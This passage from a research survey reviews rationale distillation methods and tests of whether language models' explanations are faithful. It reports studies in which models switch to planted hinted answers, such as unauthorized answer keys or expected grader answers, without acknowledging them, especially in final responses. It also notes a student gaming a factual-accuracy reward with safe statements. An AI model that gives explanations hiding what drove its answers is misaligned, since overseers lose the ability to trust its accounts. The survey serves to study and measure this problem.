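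Rewards can also have unintended effects. When the researchers tried rewarding factual accuracy, as judged by another language model, the student learned to repeat safe statements, including the one about the snow leopard. When they added the diversity reward, it wrote incomplete rationales. For example, when asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia.

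### CoPeD: correcting wrong rationales

Xie and colleagues wanted to weaken the same shortcuts as SCOTT without training students to give wrong answers. In one of their examples, the question describes a fuchsia dog leash and asks whether it is turquoise. A student trained with ordinary distillation wrote that the leash was fuchsia and then answered "yes".

Their method, CoPeD, uses a correct rationale r⁺ and an erroneous one r⁻ for each question and gives the student two tasks:

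| Task | Text the student reads | Text it learns to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | r⁺, then "the rationale is right", then the answer |
| Correct the rationale | Question, r⁻, then "the rationale is wrong" | r⁺ |

The total loss gives the two tasks equal weight. In the first task, the loss also gives less weight to doubtful examples. If Lᵣ is the loss on the rationale and Lₐ the loss on the answer, the weight of an example in a batch is proportional to

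exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ)

The sum in the inner parentheses is twice the larger of the two losses, so an example's weight depends only on that larger loss, even though the difference |Lᵣ − Lₐ| is supposed to measure how well the rationale and the answer fit together. With τ = 5, in a batch of two, an example with losses of 0.4 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with losses of 0.4 and 1.4 gets 0.4. A low answer loss may mean that the rationale supports the answer, or that the student can guess the answer from the question. In the second case, the weights would favour examples that the student solves by a shortcut.

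CoPeD also does less than SCOTT to make the student use the rationale, which weakens the case for CoPeD. SCOTT requires the student to give different answers to the same question when the rationales differ. CoPeD's answer task pairs every question with its correct answer and a rationale treated as correct, so the student can still lower the loss by learning a shortcut from question to answer.

On BIG-Bench Hard, CoPeD raised the Llama student's accuracy from 58.5% with ordinary distillation to 69.8%, and the Mistral student's from 72.5% to 75.2%. Xie and colleagues also report an increase in "faithfulness". To measure it, they showed ChatGPT and GPT-4 the question, the student's rationale and its answer, and asked whether the answer could be derived from the rationale:

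| | Yes, according to ChatGPT | Yes, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.5% | 67.9% |
| CoPeD | 83.8% | 78.5% |

This measures consistency, because the judges saw only text, not the student's computation. In the guitar example, they would accept the rationale about black clothing even if the model had relied on the repeated word. The measured improvement also depended on the judge and was 3 points according to ChatGPT and 11 according to GPT-4.

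The student models could barely distinguish their own correct rationales from incorrect ones. Having them check and correct their rationales before answering made no significant difference to accuracy. When the researchers marked which rationales had led to wrong answers, the models corrected 15% to 30% of those answers. But this feedback also reveals that the original answer was wrong, which is enough to get a yes-or-no question right.

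### Reason2Decide: explaining the model's own label

In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) kept the answer-first order and addressed a mismatch between training and use. A student usually learns to explain the correct label, but in use it has to explain the label it chose, which may be wrong. They worked mainly with notes that nurses wrote during calls to a Canadian health line. The student, a T5 model, reads a note, chooses one of 12 recommendations ranging from home care to the emergency department, and then explains its choice.

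In the first stage, the student learns only to write rationales. In the second, it learns both tasks. If x is the note, o* the correct label and e* the reference rationale, the losses are

L_label = − log P(o* | x)

L_rationale = − log P(e* | x, õ)

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_rationale

The label õ in the rationale task is either the correct one or the student's own prediction. Training uses only correct labels for the first 5% of the second stage. The probability of using the student's prediction then rises steadily to 0.9, a little under 60% of the way through the stage, and stays there. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.7 during the first 5%.

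This removes the mismatch in the student's input, but the target is still e*, which justifies the correct label. For example, one note describes a baby who repeatedly gasps for air, and the correct label is to go to the emergency department. If the student predicts a doctor's visit within 24 hours, it reads that label but still learns to write that the baby needs immediate evaluation. Such examples train the student to disregard its own label. When the prediction is correct, õ equals o*, and the procedure changes nothing.

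The 250-million-parameter student reached an F1 score of 59.9, averaged over the 12 labels, compared with 57.1 for training on labels alone and 54.5 for the better of two versions of Hsieh and colleagues' method. A language model rated the student's rationales 4.37 out of 5 for how well they justified its predictions, compared with 4.09 for the higher-rated of those two versions.

The evidence that conditioning on the student's own label caused this improvement is weak. Without it, F1 fell to 57.3, but the rationales' BERTScore stayed at 92.1 and their BLEU score only fell from 22.7 to 22.6. Leaving out the first stage lowered BLEU to about 20, so that stage probably did more for the rationales. Both scores can also be high when a student's rationale contradicts its own wrong prediction, a weakness Hase and colleagues had pointed out in BLEU. Testing whether the method makes a student explain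 its own label requires looking at the notes it labels wrongly, because averages over all notes can hide the results on those.

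## Tests of faithfulness, 2023 to 2026

To test SCOTT, researchers edited a student model's rationale and checked whether its answer changed. From 2023, such edits became the usual way to test faithfulness. Researchers change a word in the question, a hint in the prompt or a step in the reasoning, and compare the model's outputs before and after. Nobody can list every cause of a model's answer, but if an edit changes the answer, researchers know one cause and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

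### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into inputs. Whenever a model's answer changed, they checked whether its new rationale contained at least one of the inserted words. One e-SNLI premise describes a man in a black suit who plays an instrument with his symphony:

| | Original | With "blue" inserted |
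|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A tall person in a suit. | A tall person in a blue suit. |
| Model's answer | neutral | contradiction |
| Model's rationale | Not all men are tall. | A man is not a tall person. |

The new answer is correct, because the suit is black. But the rationale gives a false reason and leaves out the colour, so it fails the test.

To find words that changed answers, the researchers tried random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a T5 model to suggest insertions. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. They report two failure rates:

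Rate among changed answers = changed answers whose rationale omits the inserted words / all changed answers

Rate over all inputs = changed answers whose rationale omits the inserted words / all test inputs

They tested T5 models in the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. In the design with shared weights and rationales generated from the input only, inserting words changed the answer for 65.0% of e-SNLI inputs. The new rationale omitted the inserted words in 53.3% of these cases, or about 35% of all inputs (0.650 · 0.533). Each cell below gives the omission rate among changed answers, then the rate over all inputs.

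| Source of rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, from input only | 53% / 35% | 85% / 51% | 79% / 48% |
| Shared weights, from input and answer | 49% / 31% | 86% / 49% | 74% / 43% |
| Separate answer model, one rationale | 58% / 36% | 88% / 59% | 77% / 49% |
| Separate answer model, one rationale per option | 55% / 37% | 82% / 52% | 84% / 52% |

Atanasova and colleagues stress that the rate over all inputs does not estimate how many rationales are unfaithful. It would rise if they tried more insertions. The rate among changed answers also depends on which words are inserted. In 10 of 12 comparisons, rationales omitted random words more often than words suggested by the T5 model, perhaps because the random words were rarer in the training data.

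No design was consistently best. On e-SNLI, the last design in the table had the best corrected simulatability score in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, but here it has the highest failure rate over all inputs. A rationale can apparently help an observer predict the answer without mentioning what changed it.

The test has two weak points. An inserted word might change the answer by drawing the model's attention to other words, so a faithful rationale could mention those words instead and fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare but did not test it. A rationale can also mention the inserted word without explaining its effect. Suppose a model that relies on words shared between the two sentences reads "a woman in a red skirt plays a guitar" and the hypothesis "a woman is wearing black". Inserting "black" before "guitar" switches its answer to "entailment", and it generates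 the rationale "the woman is wearing black". The rationale passes because it contains the inserted word, but it doesn't mention that the answer changed because "black" now appears in both sentences.

### Rebuilding the input from the rationale

In a companion test, Atanasova and colleagues built a new input from only the reasons stated in each rationale. If those reasons are sufficient, the model should give the same answer.

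Most e-SNLI rationales follow templates, so researchers can extract a new premise and hypothesis from them. A model answered "neutral" for a premise about people talking outside a building and a hypothesis that they are having a chat before going in to work. Its rationale was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given the extracted premise "People are talking" and hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment" and explained that one sentence rephrased the other, which contradicts its first rationale.

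They could build such pairs for 39% to 45% of e-SNLI inputs, depending on the model. The answer changed for 17% to 24% of these pairs, which is 8% to 10% of all inputs. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the rationale and checked whether the model still picked the same sentence as nonsensical. They could do this for every input, and the models changed their choice on 23% to 40% of them.

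Some of the ComVE failures may come from the unusual inputs. A pair such as "you can't drive a computer" and "i drove my computer to the gas station" differs from the pairs the model trained on, and the model might reject the first sentence because of the negation.

### Measuring how far the answer moves

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) pointed out two problems with the word-insertion test. A model could pass every time by copying its whole input into its rationale. The test also counts an insertion only if it changes the model's answer, so it may count one that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% but ignore one that raises it from 1% to 49%, a much larger effect.

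They therefore measured the shift in all the label probabilities. If P(o) and Q(o) are the probabilities of label o before and after an insertion, its impact is the total variation distance:

I = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

For example, if the probability of "neutral" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and that of "contradiction" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the impact is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. Siegel and colleagues measured a shift of this size when they inserted "joyous" before "horses" in a premise paired with the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny". Llama 2 explained its new answer with "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

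Let M be 1 if the new rationale mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score, called the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the correlation between impact and mention over many insertions:

CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²]

Ī and M̄ are the averages of I and M. The score is positive if rationales mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Copying the input does not give a positive score, because M is then always 1.

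Siegel and colleagues prompted Llama 2 models with 20 explained examples and compared the two scores. The failure rates are those among changed answers.

| Llama 2 model and order | Failures, e-SNLI | Failures, ECQA | Failures, ComVE | CCT, e-SNLI | CCT, ECQA | CCT, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, answer-first | 32.5% | 30.4% | 81.3% | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 7 billion, rationale-first | 43.5% | 31.7% | 78.7% | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
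| 70 billion, answer-first | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| 70 billion, rationale-first | 37.2% | 28.8% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

The ECQA rationales look the most faithful by failure rate but are close to useless by correlation. They repeat much of the question, so they mention nearly every inserted word whether or not it mattered. The models learned this style from the human explanations in the prompt, so part of the result reflects how annotators wrote.

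The table also shows that neither order of answer and rationale was more faithful in general. On e-SNLI, answer-first rationales did better on both scores, even though they could not have influenced the answers, while rationale-first ones did better on both scores on ComVE.

### Wordy and terse rationales

Correlation has a bias of its own, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, discovered. Random insertions rarely change an answer. For one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on ComVE, only 1.4% did. In this invented case, 14 of 1,000 insertions change the answer:

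| Rationales | Mention of the 14 words that mattered | Mention of the 986 that didn't | Failure rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 7 | 49 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Wordy | 13 | 493 | 7% | 0.10 |

The original test strongly favours the wordy rationales, while the correlation favours the terse ones. The correlation here is the phi-CCT, a simpler version of the CCT that counts only whether the answer changed, so it needs no probabilities. If t is the share of influential words that rationales mention, f the share of other words they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others, then

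phi-CCT = √k · (t − f) / √[(t · k + f) · ((1 − t) · k + 1 − f)]

When k is small, f dominates the denominator, so mentioning unimportant words lowers the score a lot. But k depends on which words the researchers insert and is a weak indicator of the quality of the rationales.

To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted t against f for each length and measured the area under the outer boundary of the points. This score, F-AUROC, is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. A model that could write both the terse and the wordy rationales in the example would score 0.82.

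The researchers evaluated 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. Large models still failed in some cases. When the researchers inserted "grayish" before "building" in a premise about a man sweeping the ground, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's prediction changed from "neutral" (99.8% probability) to "entailment" (93.8%). Its rationale was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "grayish".

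The trend may not extend to cases where faithfulness matters most. Siegel and colleagues chose commonsense tasks, where an accurate model probably uses much the same reasons as a person. That model can produce a faithful rationale just by writing a plausible one. If a model relied on a reason that people would object to, a plausible rationale would leave it out.

### Biased prompts and edited reasoning

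In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what changed its answer. They added a feature to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a suggested answer or a set of examples in which the answer was always A. If the feature changed the model's answer and the chain of thought didn't mention it, the explanation failed the test. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the test with a question about the value of 3! and a suggestion that the answer is 3. An unfaithful model writes "3! = 3" and gives that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

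*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, left the question alone and edited the reasoning in four ways:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning and let the model continue.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots.

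If a model's own reasoning contains "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" but the model still answers 6, the answer did not follow from the text. Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer unchanged, because a change would mean that the answer depended on the exact wording.

The tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, which is a different property from the one that word insertion measures. Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this property causal faithfulness, and they call faithfulness in the usual sense explanatory faithfulness.

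Lanham and colleagues found that models depended on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. They depended on it most on AQuA and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, perhaps because they could not do these tasks well without it. Surprisingly, this dependence was not strongly related to how much chain of thought improved accuracy.

### The self-consistency criticism

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine the computation that produced them. A model could use entirely separate parameters for answers and explanations and still produce outputs that agree. Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

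To compare the tests, each was run on the same 11 models, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the share of e-SNLI examples that passed each test for four of the models. The last row gives the models' accuracy when they answered without reasoning first. Guessing would give 33%.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Mistral 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 65% | 52% | 60% | 58% |
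| Biased prompt | 1% | 38% | 47% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 32% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 59% | 100% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 38% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 23% | 21% | 54% | 37% |

The first Llama model passes on 1% of the examples in one test and 65% in another. GPT-2 gets extreme scores because its answers rarely change in response to the edits. An unchanged answer counts as a pass in the biased-prompt and paraphrasing tests and as a failure in the other three tests of chain of thought.

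The tests measure different things, so this spread doesn't show that they are all wrong. The low accuracy is a bigger problem, because most of these models were close to guessing on e-SNLI, and a model that is guessing does little reasoning that an explanation could reveal.

As an alternative, Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They estimate contributions with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a token over many combinations of the other tokens. If φⱼ is the Shapley value of token j, its share for one output token is

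rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

Averaging these shares over all the tokens in an output gives one number per input token. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between the list A for the answer and the list E for the explanation:

CC-SHAP = Σ AⱼEⱼ / √(Σ Aⱼ² · Σ Eⱼ²)

Here are invented contributions for the guitar example, reduced to three words of the premise:

| | black | skirt | guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
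| Answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Explanation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The score is 0.32 / (0.68 · 0.73), or about 0.64. If both outputs used the words in the same proportions, it would be 1.

The scores were low. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than their base versions, and model size had no clear effect.

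CC-SHAP does not require edited inputs, but it shares a limitation with Wiegreffe and colleagues' test of shared words, because two outputs can use the same word in different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that their measure also captures only self-consistency.

Their criticism applies more to passes than to failures. If inserting "blue" changes a model's answer and the rationale doesn't mention "blue", the rationale has left out something that affected the answer. Researchers can establish this without looking inside the model, and no finding about its parameters would reverse it.

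### Hints for reasoning models

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. He then ran a similar test on 12 publicly available reasoning models:

1. Ask 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two tests of academic knowledge, without hints.
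2. Choose a wrong answer to each question at random, and ask again with a hint that favours it.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. For these cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The five text hints were influential in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%). Young checked the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, and three other language models voted on the rest.

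| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 30.6 |
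| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single rate for a model therefore means little without the exact hints and judge used to measure it.

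The type of hint mattered as much as the model:

| Hint | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags contain it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

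The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint because they count different things. A keyword search counts reasoning that mentions the professor's view but then claims to settle the question independently, while a judge who asks whether the reasoning relied on that view does not. The judge's question is closer to a test of faithfulness, but the judge has only the text to go by.

Some switches may also have been accidental. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to position A, and models switched to that answer in 186 cases. If a similar number of the 650 cases in the first row were accidental, the hint had no influence in more than a quarter of them, and the models had none to acknowledge.

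The opposite error is citing a hint as a reason for an answer it did not affect. A model that cited the hint every time would have a perfect acknowledgement rate, just as a model that copies its input passes the word-insertion test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for such false positives and still found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models.

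*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. A hint might lead a model to examine option B first, and the calculation it then writes might produce its answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This defence is weaker when the written argument would not have led to B without the hint, and the acknowledgement rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

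Readers who see only the final response are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports nearly the same averages, 87.8% and 32.8%. Only 0.5% of its cases mentioned the hint in the response but not in the reasoning. If mentions in the two texts were independent, that share would be (1 − 0.878) · 0.328, or 4.0%.

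Young describes the gap as systematic suppression. Keyword counts can't establish suppression, because a short response may omit the hint just as it omits most of the other reasoning. The gap still matters for self-rationalizing models, because a brief justification is more like the response than like the long reasoning before it.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

A model can also explain its answer by stating what would change it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models label film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, then edit each text as little as possible so that their own label would change. The models then labelled the edited texts. If f(x) is a model's label for text x and x′ is its edited version, the score over N texts is

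Flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Each doubling of model size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also edited more of the words that annotators had marked as evidence.

However, a high flip rate can reflect general competence as well as self-knowledge. A model that changes "I really hated this movie" to "I really loved this movie" will flip its own label, but the same edit would flip the label of almost any competent classifier. Making the edit requires a general ability to recognize positive reviews, but no particular knowledge of the model itself.

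When models had to give a rationale identifying the key evidence before editing, their edits were smaller and matched the annotators' evidence more closely, but they flipped fewer labels. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the models' decisions.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested whether faithful explanations are more useful as examples in a prompt. They compared explanations written by people, by the tested model and by another language model on six benchmarks. On classification tasks, adding explanations often raised accuracy, and those from another model often worked as well as human ones. Selecting the tested model's own explanations by faithfulness score brought only small average gains, and two faithfulness measures led to substantially different selections.

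The results from Dhaini and colleagues are weak evidence about the value of faithfulness, because every example in their prompts was a question the tested model had first answered wrongly. They had the model write a new explanation for the correct answer, which can't describe how it reached its original answer. They also replaced explanations with unrelated ones, and the models were only partly robust to the swap, so the content of the explanations did matter.

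*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of self-explanations, reporting that they help an observer predict a model's behaviour. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. In this form of counterfactual simulation, an explanation that merely repeats the original answer does not help the observer.

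Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the same comparison. If g is the simulator, x the original question, r the reasoning, y the answer, and x′ and y′ the related question and the model's answer to it, the benefit of the reasoning is

1[g(x, r, y, x′) = y′] − 1[g(x, y, x′) = y′]

A value of −1 means that the reasoning misled the simulator. The test uses only related questions that the model and the simulator would answer differently, so a simulator that just gives its own answer will be wrong. This addresses a problem that Poché and colleagues had found, in which simulators matched a classifier's answers without needing an explanation.

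For hints, Hase and Potts also penalize false claims of influence. Their score is √(t · (1 − f)), where t is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects from the reasoning and f is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. If the reasoning always named the hint as an influence, f would be 1 and the score would be 0.

They found that larger models were not more faithful before any special training. Young also found almost no relation between size and faithfulness, but Siegel and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong one. The results probably differ because the tests do. Word insertion and self-editing use tasks where understanding the text helps a model give the right reasons, so more capable models score higher. A hint test checks whether the model mentions an influence unrelated to the subject, so knowing more about the subject doesn't help.

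### What a pass and a failure mean

Failing a test usually shows a definite fault in one explanation, but passing rules out only the fault being tested. The word-insertion and hint tests provide no evidence either way if the edit leaves the answer unchanged.

| Test | What a failure supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | The rationale omits something that changed the answer. | The rationale names it, but may misstate its role or have copied it. |
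| Rebuilt input | The stated reasons are not enough for the answer, unless the new input is too unusual. | The reasons are enough, but the model may not have used them. |
| Impact and mention (CCT, F-AUROC) | Over many inputs, mentions give no sign of which words mattered. | Influential words appear more often on average. This does not vouch for any single rationale. |
| Biased prompt or hint | The reasoning omits an influence. The rest may be accurate. | The reasoning names this influence. Others may remain hidden. |
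| Edited reasoning | The answer does not depend on the edited part. | The answer depends on the text, which may still be incomplete. |
| Input contributions (CC-SHAP) | The answer and the explanation rely on different words. | They rely on the same words, perhaps in different ways. |
| Model's own counterfactual | The model wrongly predicted the effect of its edit. | The edit changes the answer, as it might for any competent model. |
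| Prediction on changed inputs | The explanation does not help this observer with these inputs. | It carries information about the model's behaviour on similar inputs. |

Some tests could miss the shortcut in the guitar example. Comparing input contributions may not reveal it, because the answer and the rationale both depend on "black". The e-SNLI reconstruction test would skip the rationale, because "a black mesh skirt" is not a full sentence. Prediction on changed inputs would expose the shortcut if the inputs included the red skirt with the black guitar.

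## What students learn from rationales, 2021 to 2026

Faithfulness tests usually change what a finished model reads or writes. Researchers can also change the rationales a student trains on and measure the effect on its accuracy. In experiments where students chose among a few given labels, scrambled rationales still helped, and students did not have to write a rationale before answering to benefit. These results suggest that rationales helped for some reason other than teaching the student to reason its way to an answer. Reasoning first seems to matter more when a student has to work out an answer instead of choosing a label.

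### Scarce explanations

Jang and Lukasiewicz studied the common case where labels are plentiful but explanations are not. They kept all the labels in e-SNLI and CoS-E, withheld some of the explanations, and trained four systems from T5 models with 220 million parameters. The column headings give the share of explanations they kept.

| | e-SNLI, 10% | e-SNLI, 100% | CoS-E 1.11, 30% | CoS-E 1.11, 100% |
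|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first pipeline | 90.8% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Answer-first single model | 87.7% | 90.9% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Rationale-first pipeline | 83.9% | 89.2% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Rationale-first pipeline, predictor trained on generated rationales | 90.2% | 90.3% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

They conclude that the answer-first pipeline makes the best use of limited data. But its predictor was trained on every label and no explanations, so its accuracy doesn't change when there are fewer explanations. The systems in the second and third rows could use only examples with explanations, so with a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations they also had only a tenth of the labels. Explanations hardly improved accuracy, if at all, in this experiment. Even with all the explanations, the single model was just 0.1 points ahead of the label-only predictor on e-SNLI, and it was 4.3 points behind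 on CoS-E.

With all the explanations available, the two rationale-first pipelines differ only in whether the predictor trained on human or generated explanations. Both predictors use generated explanations at test time. Training on generated explanations raised accuracy on CoS-E from 46.9% to 55.9%. A predictor trained on human explanations apparently comes to rely on them, and then answers incorrectly when the explainer writes a poor one. A rationale-first student faces the same problem, because it trains on its teacher's rationales but has to answer from its own.

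### Do rationales discourage shortcuts?

Even if rationales don't raise overall accuracy, they might teach a model to rely less on shortcuts like the repeated word in the guitar example. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They first searched the training data for features that occurred with one label significantly more often than expected by chance. The strongest in SNLI was word overlap. If at least 80% of a hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, the label tended to be entailment. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction. They found 3,496 such features in SNLI but only 43 in CommonsenseQA.

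They then picked out a hard subset of the test data, where the cues point to a wrong label, and an easy subset, where the cues point to the right one. A model that relies on the cues will do much better on the easy subset. They also used outside datasets, including one in which people had edited sentence pairs to change the label.

They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters in the answer-first order. The table shows how human rationales changed the results of one, the larger BART, after training on 1,000 pairs. In the last row, each pair had another pair's rationale.

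| | Full test set | Edited pairs | Hard subset | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 14.7 |
| Change with matching rationales | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Change with mismatched rationales | −0.6 | −2.1 | −2.5 | +4.2 |

Matching rationales helped a little and mismatched ones hurt, so the benefit doesn't come just from training on more text. But the changes in the last column are only slightly larger than their standard errors.

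The benefit did not last as the training data grew, and with tens of thousands of pairs, rationales made most of the models rely more on cues. Larger models gained more than smaller ones of the same family, but the comparison covers only two sizes per family. The effects were less consistent on CommonsenseQA. Li, Hessel and colleagues had found a much larger benefit on edited film reviews, but their student model wrote its reasoning before answering.

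The kind of rationale also mattered. On 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Shortening the second kind to the length of the first didn't help. Ross and colleagues suggest that rationales are more useful when their words relate to the correct answer, but they did not test this directly.

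### Scrambled rationales

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested what students learn from rationales. The teacher, Mistral 7B, generated a rationale for each question, given the correct answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the rationale was that bodybuilders are usually stronger. The students were the small models GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Google's Gemma 2B.

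In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the words of every rationale before training. In others, they replaced each rationale with 15 tokens. These are the students' accuracies on CommonsenseQA:

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale-first | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Rationale-first, shuffled | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
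| Answer-first | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Answer-first, shuffled | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Answer-first, 15 key tokens | 71.3% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| Answer-first, 15 key tokens, shuffled | 71.2% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| Answer-first, 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Answer-first training gave the best results for all three students, and also did so on OpenbookQA and QuaRel. Shuffling the words in the rationales lowered answer-first students' scores on CommonsenseQA by at most 1.5 points, so they did not need coherent arguments.

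Shuffling greatly reduced the accuracy of the rationale-first students, which had learned to generate scrambled text and then an answer. This shows that the text before an answer can make the answer wrong, but it doesn't show that students reason from coherent text. Some of the students may not have given usable answers, since they scored 32.9%, 45.3% and 20.5% on QuaRel, which has two options, and guessing would be expected to score 50%.

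Masking gave similar results. When the researchers replaced up to about 20% of a rationale's tokens with a mask symbol, accuracy fell only slightly, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. At 60%, rationale-first students did worse than students trained on labels alone. With heavy masking, rationale-first students often generated long strings of mask symbols, sometimes until they reached the length limit. Answer-first students kept some advantage over label-only students up to 60% masking and matched them beyond that.

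To choose the 15 key tokens, the researchers used integrated gradients on a GPT-2 model trained in the rationale-first order. The method moves from a neutral input x′ to the actual text x in p small steps and adds up how strongly token i affects the model's output f along the way:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/p) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/p)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

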